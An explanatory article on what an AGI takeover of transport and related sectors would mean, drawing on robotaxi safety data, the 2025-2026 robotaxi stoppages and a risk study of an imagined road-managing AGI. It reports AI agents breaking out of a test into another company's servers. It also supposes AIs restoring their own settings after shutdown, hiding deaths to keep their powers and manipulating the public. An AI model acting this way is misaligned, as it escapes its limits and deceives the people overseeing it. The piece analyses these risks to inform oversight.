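# Artificial general intelligence running transport, financial markets, healthcare and the distribution of goods: what a takeover would involve

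## What would count as an AI taking over these systems?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and a few executives think one may already exist. Such a system could in principle plan and make decisions for transport, financial markets, healthcare and the distribution of goods. People call that prospect a takeover, but they also use the word when a warehouse buys scheduling software or when machines revolt in a film.

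Each of the four sectors involves many kinds of work. Transport includes driving, flying and sailing, but also traffic control, timetabling, crew scheduling and repairs. Firms in financial markets set prices, trade, lend, make payments and settle trades, which means exchanging the money and the asset. In healthcare, doctors and nurses diagnose and treat patients, while other hospital staff assign beds, fill shifts and keep the pharmacy stocked. Distribution includes forecasting what shops will sell, then ordering, storing and delivering the goods.

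These four systems make sense as one subject because people need all of them daily and none runs for long without the others. A hospital pharmacy relies on a haulier for deliveries. The haulier buys fuel through a payment network and on credit from a bank. The bank needs staff who can get to work, and workers in all four systems sometimes need a doctor. A country that could once manage for a week without automated lorry dispatch might no longer be able to after its pharmacies and food shops have planned their stock around it.

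### AGI, agents and misalignment

No single definition of AGI has won general acceptance. In its 2018 charter OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) graded systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. A "competent" AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of those adults and an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "emerging", which is below all of these levels and roughly the standard of an unskilled person. METR, a research organisation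 that measures what AI models can do, defines AGI in its briefing *AGI* as AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including projects that last months.

People disagree about whether any system of 2026 qualifies as artificial general intelligence because definitions require different levels of breadth, skill and independence, and a model can meet one definition but not another. The models' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems but 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows, according to company figures reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

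When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games, did not endorse the claim. Astra scored 99.9% on the games in one test setup and 62.7% in the setup that treats every company's model alike. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote that the games' fixed rules and closed goals limit what they can show about the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the hidden parameters of a definition largely decide whether a system meets it.

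Whether a system has taken over a sector depends on the position it occupies there, which its intelligence only partly determines. METR's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and Morris and colleagues do not require physical skill either, but much of the work in these four sectors is lifting, nursing, driving and repair. An AGI in METR's sense could decide what every lorry in a country carries without being able to load one. Morris and colleagues also define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. A hospital could use an AGI only to draft letters while a far weaker program allocated all the beds.

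The systems most likely to occupy such positions are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools or machines. A chatbot asked about a delayed shipment only gives advice, while an agent can find the shipment, compare carriers, book one, write to the customer, and start again if the carrier cancels. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this kind of work requires a model to keep hold of a goal through many decisions and corrections. OpenAI claims that Astra can update records, fill out forms and install software largely on its own once it has a goal.

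Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want, and it requires no malice. A manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog of complaints wants satisfied customers, but an agent that closes every complaint unread has followed the instruction literally. In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none of the cases. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from the model's own developer and covers only one kind of overreach. Live Science reports that safety concerns have since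 led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Four meanings of takeover

The mildest form of what people call a takeover is delegated operation, or ordinary automation, in which the AI makes routine decisions but people still set its goals and can replace it. For example, a supermarket might let software reorder its milk, and the manager can overrule or replace the software if it orders badly. Delegated systems do fail, sometimes with deaths, but the people in charge can find the fault and change the system. The danger specific to a takeover begins when they can no longer do this.

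People depend on an AI when they keep the right to withdraw it but cannot do so without severe harm. Societies already depend on electricity in this way, so dependence alone does not prove bad judgment. But once people depend on a system, its supplier can raise the price, a regulator may hesitate to suspend it when it is faulty, and a fault that would once have caused a few hours' inconvenience can leave shop shelves empty. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could give up their influence over society through a long series of steps toward dependence, each sensible when taken.

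People have lost control of an AI when they can no longer correct, stop or replace it in practice, whatever their legal powers. A hospital that merely depends on an AI can still switch it off, though nobody dares to. If the hospital has lost control, the system keeps running even after staff try to switch it off. The distinction becomes less clear when withdrawing the system would do so much harm that no minister or hospital director would ever accept it, because a working off switch then gives them little control.

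Seizure, the kind of takeover closest to those in films, means that an AI or a small group using one takes control of a system against the will of the people entitled to run it. One argument for expecting an AI to do this is that power is useful for almost any goal. But seizure does not require a misaligned AI, because a small group plotting to take control could use one that obeyed them perfectly.

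METR uses "loss of control" for everything from people passively giving up oversight to an AI actively undermining it. The broad term makes sense because handing over work can give an AI the means to undermine oversight. METR also warns that a misaligned AGI that automated major corporate or government functions would have access to power and resources it could misuse for sabotage. But the remedies differ enough to justify separate terms. Spare equipment and trained staff help against dependence on an AI, but they help less against an AI that is working against people and has planned for them.

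### Three questions, and a city's traffic signals

Three questions are enough to place a real system on this scale: who sets its goals, who carries out its decisions, and who can stop or replace it in practice?

Discussions of automation tend to focus on who carries out decisions. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from "no AI", where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous. They stress that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not oblige anyone to choose them. They list de-skilling through over-reliance as a risk from the tool level onwards, but misalignment and the concentration of power only at the agent level. An organisation could therefore lose the skills to operate without its AI well before it lets the AI act alone. Conversely, a fully autonomous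 system is still a case of delegated operation if a tested replacement is ready.

The question about stopping is mainly whether people could stop in practice, not whether they have the right to. A contract may allow a city to dismiss its supplier on thirty days' notice, but this is little use if no other supplier's software works with the city's equipment, or if the only person who knew the old system has retired.

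Suppose a city brings an AI into its traffic-signal control room. The engineers there decide how long each approach to a junction gets a green light, and how long after one junction turns green the next one does, so that a stream of cars hits fewer red lights.

| What the AI does | Who sets its goals | Who carries out its decisions | Who can stop or replace it in practice | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
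| Advises the engineers | The city | The engineers | The engineers, at once | Advice; no takeover in any sense |
| Sets the timings | The city | The AI | The engineers, within hours | Delegated operation |
| Becomes the only thing that can set them | The city on paper, the AI in the details | The AI | The city, at the price of gridlock | Dependence |
| Resists or survives attempts to change it | The AI, or whoever commands it | The AI | Nobody in the control room | Loss of control, or seizure |

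As an adviser, the AI reads traffic counts from sensors in the road and proposes signal timings, which an engineer accepts, changes or rejects. Then the city connects it to the signals. It changes the timings every few minutes, too often for anyone to approve each change, under goals the city wrote: keep the average delay low, let no pedestrian wait longer than ninety seconds, and clear the way for ambulances. The old timing plans stay on file, and twice a year the engineers practise switching back to them.

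A city can come to depend on an AI without anyone deciding that it should. The engineers who know the old traffic signal plans retire, and the city leaves their posts empty because the AI does the work. New housing and bus lanes make those plans useless, and traffic grows until the streets can handle it only with the AI's signal timings. The council can still vote to switch the AI off, but ambulances would be stuck in traffic the next morning. This could happen without AGI, since a narrow system, like the kind that drives a driverless car, could make a city this dependent.

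The goals shift too, and this is harder to notice. An instruction to keep delay low doesn't specify how many seconds of a pedestrian's time are worth one second of a driver's, so the AI makes that trade-off thousands of times a day as it times the signals. If the city's engineers can no longer compare those timings with a plan of their own, the city loses control of the trade-off and the AI's choice becomes the policy, even if the council has not changed its instructions.

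An AI running a city's traffic signals might resist correction. If its goal were to keep delays low and it had access to the city's accounts, it could treat a shutdown as another cause of delay and restore its settings each time the engineers changed them, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. Corrections might also fail without any resistance from the AI. The engineers' commands might pass through software that the AI operates, or the bus and ambulance systems might keep sending its old timings back to the junctions, undoing each correction within hours. In both cases the city has lost control. It is a seizure if the AI, or an insider with its passwords, deliberately takes command of the signals against the city's will, for example to close the roads around a parliament. Control room staff might need days to work out which of these had happened.

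## How does a general system differ from a driverless car?

A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, is a narrow system because its developers built and tested it for one bounded task. It makes thousands of decisions on every trip without human approval, and a mistake can kill someone. A general system takes on many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each, and people would need different evidence to trust it as much.

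### How a robotaxi drives

The car first measures what is around it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its newest cars with 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and microphones that pick up sirens, according to company figures in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, while a radar measures how fast something is approaching and works better in rain. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that the sensors overlap so that the car can still detect a pedestrian when one kind is working badly.

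The software then predicts what other road users will do. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van might stop or might swing out into the lane, and the software estimates how likely each path is. It compares the paths the car could take and picks one that avoids a collision, obeys the traffic rules and still makes progress. It repeats this cycle many times a second, so it usually replaces a wrong prediction with a better one within a moment.

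When the software cannot make sense of a scene, such as a police officer waving cars around a burst water main, the car can contact a human agent, who supplies information about the situation. Waymo calls this remote assistance, and says an outside audit found that its programme follows good industry practice. In remote driving, a person steers the car from a distance, but American crash reports do not clearly separate this from remote assistance. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo listed no operator when its driverless cars crashed, while its former rival Cruise listed a remote one.

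The public does not know how often robotaxis need help, because Waymo and six other companies declined to tell Senator Ed Markey, according to CoMotion's *Autonomous imperfections* (2026). A robotaxi's safety record reflects the performance of both the car and its support desk. A fleet that needed help twice a day could have the same crash statistics as one that needed it every ten minutes, but the second would be much harder to run if the support desk lost its connection.

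Each service has an operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, roads, weather, speeds) in which its developer intends the driving system to work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains the differences. At Level 2 a person must stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. At Level 3 the person can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, drives without supervision but only in certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive without supervision in all conditions, but none exists yet.

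This boundary makes testing possible. If a car drives only on the surface streets of Phoenix, its developer can list the junctions, speeds and weather it will meet, rehearse rare hazards in simulation, and compare its crashes with those of people on the same streets. Proving safety through test driving alone could take billions of miles, so researchers look for faster methods. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that runs a driving system through 118 fifteen-second test cases and converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate. Such a sample is informative only if the researchers know what range of situations it has to represent.

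The boundary of a driverless car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to drive) can move, but each move requires more evidence. The National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026) describes a growing number and variety of these domains. The companies that supply the technology still manage the cars in specialised fleets, and it is unclear whether self-driving will ever reach privately owned cars on a large scale.

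### Waymo's safety record

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). It covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. The researchers counted Waymo's crashes from reports required by American regulators, and calculated the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers examined eleven crash types and found no significant increase in any of them.

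Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. These results come from Waymo's own research, but an independent study broadly supports them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%.

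The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes, and the results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

Empty seats also make robotaxi crashes look milder, because a car on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

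Other limits are harder to answer. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a tougher comparison. Waymo leaves freeways out of its figures because its cars have driven too few miles on them. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the total mileage is still too small to compare death rates. I still think the evidence is strong for city streets in mild weather, but it has no bearing on whether an AI could decide where a country should send its lorries.

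### What a general system would add

Suppose a flood closes the bridge that a wholesaler's lorries cross to deliver medicines. A driving system could take a lorry round by another road, if that road was inside its operational design domain. A general agent told to "keep the hospitals supplied" would have a much wider range of tasks. It might work out which hospital will run out first, find a haulier with refrigerated lorries, rearrange the drivers' shifts and write to the pharmacists. If a strike stopped the lorries the following month, it could apply general knowledge of logistics and employment to a problem it had not been trained on. A driving system that had never been used in snow, by contrast, would need new testing before its first winter.

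The two systems also plan over different periods. A robotaxi plans its movements a few seconds ahead, within a trip that ends when the passenger gets out. The agent might pursue its goal for weeks, and rent a cold store today because it expects a shortage next month. It would act through software tools such as email, payments and stock databases, so it could affect any organisation whose systems accepted its commands, whereas a robotaxi's software acts mainly through one car's steering, brakes and motor.

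Nobody could list in advance every situation the agent might encounter, so it has no defined boundary to be tested against, as a robotaxi does. The wholesaler could let the agent book lorries but not sign contracts, or cap its spending. Such limits are useful, but they restrict only the agent's actions, not the situations it might encounter. An agent that can use a computer might also get around them, for example by finding a password, whereas a car can't leave Phoenix that way. OpenAI's agents got out of their test and into Hugging Face's servers.

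### Reliability over long tasks

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task once, but running a sector requires doing the task correctly almost every time. This difference is the reliability gap. METR measures part of it with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, METR's figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026).

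A model that fails half the time is no use for running a pharmacy, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. By a rough calculation, an agent that completed half of its sixteen-hour tasks, and was equally likely to fail in every minute, would complete 80% of tasks that take about five hours and 99% of those that take about fourteen minutes. This probably overstates how reliable real agents are, since there are also short tasks that a given model cannot do at all.

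The same problem appears when we count decisions instead of hours. If each decision is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.99^100, or 37%. If each is right 99.99% of the time, the chance is 99%.

| Chance that each decision is right | All of 10 are right | All of 100 are right | All of 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
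| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that errors are independent and that a single one spoils the whole task. In real work, errors can often be corrected. A robotaxi replaces a bad prediction a fraction of a second later, and a dispatcher notices when a lorry fails to arrive. An agent that checks its work can also do better than the table suggests. But in a long plan, an error may be discovered late. An agent might misread a drug's storage temperature on the first day and arrange two weeks of deliveries around it. A second copy of the same model might not catch the mistake, because it may misread the temperature in the same way.

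Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. To calculate an equivalent rate for an agent running a supply network, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a failure and what unit of operation to use in place of miles.

### General models in cars and robots

The line between narrow and general systems is becoming less clear because developers now put general models inside machines. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and written instructions and produce movements, and researchers are trying them in robots and driving. Other researchers use language models to connect the driver and the car. *ELI*, for example, describes an interface, tested in simulation, that lets a person talk with an automated car and take part in its decisions.

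In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) call a vehicle agentic if it can interpret goals, reason about alternatives and use outside tools. They distinguish this from autonomy, which they define as carrying out a task without external control. A robotaxi can be highly autonomous but barely agentic, while a human-driven car could carry an AI that plans the day and negotiates the stops. Their scale of agency runs from cruise control at Level 0 to a Level 4 vehicle that detects its own faults, books the repair and reports damaged roads to the city. These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation. In one of their examples, a highly agentic car would infer that an unresponsive passenger had suffered a heart attack and seek outside help.

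Yu and colleagues expect these abilities to supplement conventional driving software in the near term, not replace it. If so, a car might contain a general model that chooses the hospital and a narrow system that drives there. Engineers could test the driving much as they do now, but would find it harder to test the choice of hospital or to predict what the model might do with its other tools. The same division could appear in a warehouse, where a general model gives orders to robots that only lift boxes.

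### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could do all of this work without a general agent, though he accepted that people could build one. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, a budget and a deadline. One service might translate, another design an engine and another compare plans for people to choose from. AI services would also develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover every task. No service would need goals of its own that lasted beyond its job.

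The usual reply is that integrated agents would outcompete the services. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already made that case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that if people have to approve each step an AI takes, a rival that lets its AI act alone will be faster and cheaper. He also argued that an AI that chooses its own actions can learn more, because it can decide what to try and what information to collect. In the flood example, separate services for routes, stock and staffing would have to pass the problem back and forth, while one agent could consider all of it together.

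The dispute is over whether coordinating many services takes more effort than checking one agent. I think the answer differs from job to job. Driving supports Drexler's view so far, because a mistake can kill someone, the task repeats millions of times, and a company can test a narrow system thoroughly. Office work supports the reply more, since one general model can already draft letters, fill in forms and write software, and many mistakes are easy to fix. Dispatching ambulances or releasing payments resembles office work, but mistakes can be as serious as in driving. Competition may push organisations to use general agents for such jobs before anyone can test them as thoroughly as a robotaxi.

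If Drexler is right, a takeover by one system is less likely, because no single service has both the goal and the reach to carry one out. People could still come to depend on thousands of services they no longer understood, and the few people who coordinated those services could use them to seize control. The services might also fail together if most ran on the same underlying model. If the reply is right, one agent could hold the plans, passwords and supplier contacts for several sectors at once. A misaligned agent in that position would already have much of what it needed to seize control, and switching it off would interrupt deliveries, payments and hospital rotas on the same day.

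## What would it take for AI to run transport?

Running transport includes driving vehicles, dispatching them, setting traffic signals and tolls, and keeping aircraft apart. An AI could do any one of these jobs while people kept doing the rest. Robotaxis have made driving the most visible example, but whoever does the other jobs has more influence over movement across a whole city.

### Driving, dispatch, signals and air traffic

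Robotaxis drive without supervision in some cities, but only in the areas and conditions they are designed for. Some metro lines have run without drivers for decades, because fences keep everyone else off the track. Nearly all lorries, buses and private cars still have a human driver.

A dispatcher decides which vehicle goes where, and when. Ride-hailing companies gave most of this work to software years ago, even though people drive the cars. A program matches each passenger with a nearby car and raises the price when cars run short. A robotaxi company must also decide where its empty cars wait and when they charge, and it can easily have too many in the wrong place. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling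 Up*, took these figures from the state regulator's data and suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo may be moving cars into new territory.

Many cities already have traffic signals that adjust their own timings, and some toll roads charge more as traffic builds up. Engineers and officials set limits on this software. A general system could plan signals, tolls, bus timetables and roadworks together. Before a football match, for example, it might raise the toll on the road past the stadium, add trains and postpone a repair. Some of those choices are political, since a toll affects who can afford the fast road.

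Air traffic control would be the hardest of these jobs to hand over. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of its journey, but controllers on the ground still assign altitudes, directions and speeds, and pilots can refuse an unsafe instruction. A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings can stop at the roadside, but an airliner has to keep flying until it lands. An AI that replaced the controllers would therefore have to keep working despite its own faults, or pass dozens of aircraft to people who had not been following them.

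### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities in the autumn of 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. Uber planned to have 700 robotaxis by the end of the year. In February Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and by September the figure had passed half a million, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. That was about half of Waymo's target of a million a week by the end of 2026, described in Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*.

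Half a million rides a week among 4,000 cars is about 18 rides per car per day. At that rate, Waymo would need 8,000 cars to provide a million rides a week, and it reportedly wants that many cars by the end of 2026. Citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will spend some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October on them. In November, InsideEVs still put the fleet at about 4,000, which left Waymo less than two months to reach 8,000.

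Americans own roughly 280 million motor vehicles, so even 20,000 robotaxis would be only about one vehicle in 14,000. But robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities and spend much more of the day driving than private cars do, so one city could come to depend on them while people elsewhere hardly noticed.

Financial losses may slow the expansion. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

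The service also needs people. Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey how often its cars need help, but the California data gives a partial answer. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car, or about one every 206 miles and 1,760 a day. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, even though the cars drove 18% further. If that rate holds, a fleet that drives five times as far will need five times as much help, as well as more depot workers to charge and repair the cars.

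### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless cars froze in the middle of rides, and some stood in intersections while drivers swerved around them (Mijares Torres, 2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when its service was new, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road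 for an answer while traffic built up behind them.

Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began telling all its cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but Waymo also removed some human checks because they were causing delays. Other operators will be tempted to do the same as their fleets grow.

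The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that robotaxis that lose contact with their remote staff could become a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's account attributes the problem to the backlog of requests and does not mention the networks. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog, but it would not help a car that could not reach them. That car would have to get off the road on its own.

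### Wuhan, March 2026

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, a city in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, so the fault may not have affected most of them. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

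Some of the cars had stopped on elevated roads, but police knew of no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean newspaper, mentions reports of rear-end collisions. Stopping is the usual way to make a faulty machine safe, but on a fast road at night it creates a new danger, which multiplies when a hundred cars stop in different places.

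The support system failed the passengers too. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, and the call was cut off each time, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Local police blamed a "system failure". The Chinese site reported in August that the fault was in a cloud system (computers outside the cars), but gave no technical detail. The Straits Times' *China resumes robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July. Other operators therefore had no public findings to check their own systems against.

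Engineers call an event like this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems at once because they share a component. Human drivers also make mistakes, but a thousand of them rarely all stop at the same time. Waymo's crash record, however good, did not show the risk of the San Francisco stoppage.

In response, three Chinese agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis in April and told local governments to carry out their own safety reviews. According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, regulators also suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. Companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service closed, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their fleets running elsewhere in China.

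The industry review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had begun issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go began taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts at the start of August, about four months after the failure.

This was still delegated operation, in the sense used earlier for traffic signals. Officials could close Wuhan's robotaxi service because residents still had buses, trains and human taxi drivers. If robotaxis had replaced most of those drivers, a four-month closure would have kept people from work and hospital appointments, and officials might have felt they had to put the cars back on the road before anyone understood the fault.

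### MILTON, an imagined AGI in charge of the roads

Apollo Go and Waymo only run fleets. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the only formal study of what could go wrong if an AGI managed a whole road network. The team, mostly human-factors researchers (who study how people and machines work together), imagined a system called MILTON that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050.

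The state government owns MILTON and gives it four goals: make the roads safe, keep traffic moving, limit environmental damage and keep costs sustainable. MILTON controls driverless cars, electronic signs, road equipment and surveillance systems. People still drive some of the cars on the roads, and the researchers did not expect this to end by 2050. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists supervises MILTON.

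The researchers began by drawing three maps. The first showed the five main tasks of running the road system, divided into 37 sub-tasks. The second showed 33 actors, including MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers, local government and phone apps. The third showed 41 kinds of information, such as crash data, traffic status and MILTON's plans. They then worked out what information each task or actor would need from the others.

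Next, one researcher went through every connection, imagined that one piece of information did not arrive, and wrote down what would go wrong. If MILTON did not pass crash data to vehicle manufacturers, for example, the manufacturers would miss a chance to design safer cars. If driverless cars did not report the traffic around them, MILTON would plan routes badly. Other researchers reviewed the results.

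They found 363 risks, 141 between tasks and 222 between actors. One risk can affect several things, so the rows below add up to more than 363.

| What the risk concerns | Between tasks | Between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none listed | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
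| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these are everyday failures, such as a hazard warning that never reaches a driver. The 21 risks of removal from human control mostly concern what MILTON's supervisors know. Without its plans, explanations or simulations of what might happen next, they cannot check whether it is still pursuing the goals they gave it. McLean and colleagues say this could happen by accident or on purpose. For instance, MILTON might hide a rise in deaths so that nobody reduced its powers.

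The study gives no reason to think that MILTON would choose to do this, because the method starts by assuming that the information does not arrive. But the study does identify a weak point. People monitor only one of the five main tasks, the management of MILTON itself, while MILTON monitors the roads. Supervisors with no independent view of the traffic would have trouble noticing that MILTON's reports were wrong.

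The 73 public-relations risks are more unusual. McLean and colleagues gave MILTON the task of managing its own relations with the public, which connects to all its other tasks. They count it as a risk that if MILTON explains its performance badly, people may distrust it and the government may remove it. But the public's ability to get rid of MILTON is also a safeguard, and an AI that is good at protecting its reputation could weaken it.

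### Why a road manager would watch people and try to persuade them

MILTON would need widespread monitoring to pursue its goals. To prevent crashes, it would need data on the location and speed of vehicles, the condition of the road and how people are behaving. To plan trips, it would need data on where people want to go. McLean and colleagues add that it would need information about whether people accept the system and are satisfied with it, and about their health and wellbeing. They question how much of this surveillance society would accept.

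A driverless car also monitors the street, but only around itself and mainly to complete a trip. A system that combined such observations with phone data and traffic camera footage could reconstruct most people's movements. An insider who wanted to find a journalist's source or follow an opposition politician could use records that MILTON had collected only to reduce congestion.

MILTON could command a driverless car, but it would probably have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It would have to influence them through phone apps, social media, radio and the news. The researchers measured how few steps each actor in their map needs to reach the others. Phone apps scored highest, followed by the police, with social media and news media joint third. An app could help a cyclist by advising them to avoid an icy bridge, but it could also give them false or one-sided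 information.

McLean and colleagues describe how a system told to reduce crashes could act against human drivers, because they cause crashes. It could run a social media campaign against them, lobby the government to restrict them, influence insurers to charge them more, or make the roads less pleasant for them to use. Each step would serve the safety goal, even if the public had never agreed to give up driving. The researchers even suggest that a more advanced MILTON would recommend abolishing the road system. This is speculation, but the smaller steps would require only a badly specified goal and access to the right channels.

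### How much weight the study can bear

McLean and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of the 363 failures is or how many people it would hurt, so the ratio of almost nine safety risks to every control risk does not show that safety risks are more likely or more harmful. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. If they had split "traffic status" into speeds and queue lengths, they would have found more risks on the same roads.

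Nobody outside the team validated the maps or the risks. The researchers defend this by citing their long experience in road safety and pointing out that no such system exists, so no outside expert could know about one. They also left out cyberattacks and what MILTON might do with an internet connection, two of the more obvious ways to lose control of it.

According to the methods section, the map of actors includes only MILTON's own links with the other 32 actors, which would allow at most 64 one-way links, but the results report 546. It is therefore unclear which network the scores for apps and social media describe, so they are better treated as a prompt for discussion than as a measurement.

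The study is still useful as a checklist. An engineer could take any of the links and ask what the road system would do if that link failed. In San Francisco, that would have meant asking where each car would stop if the cars lost their connection to the support desk.

### One controller or many

The case for putting one system in charge is that drivers who each choose the best route for themselves can leave everyone worse off. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem a century ago. Suppose 1,000 drivers go to work by one of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half choose it and 60 if all do. The short road is never slower, so they all take it and spend 60 minutes in traffic.

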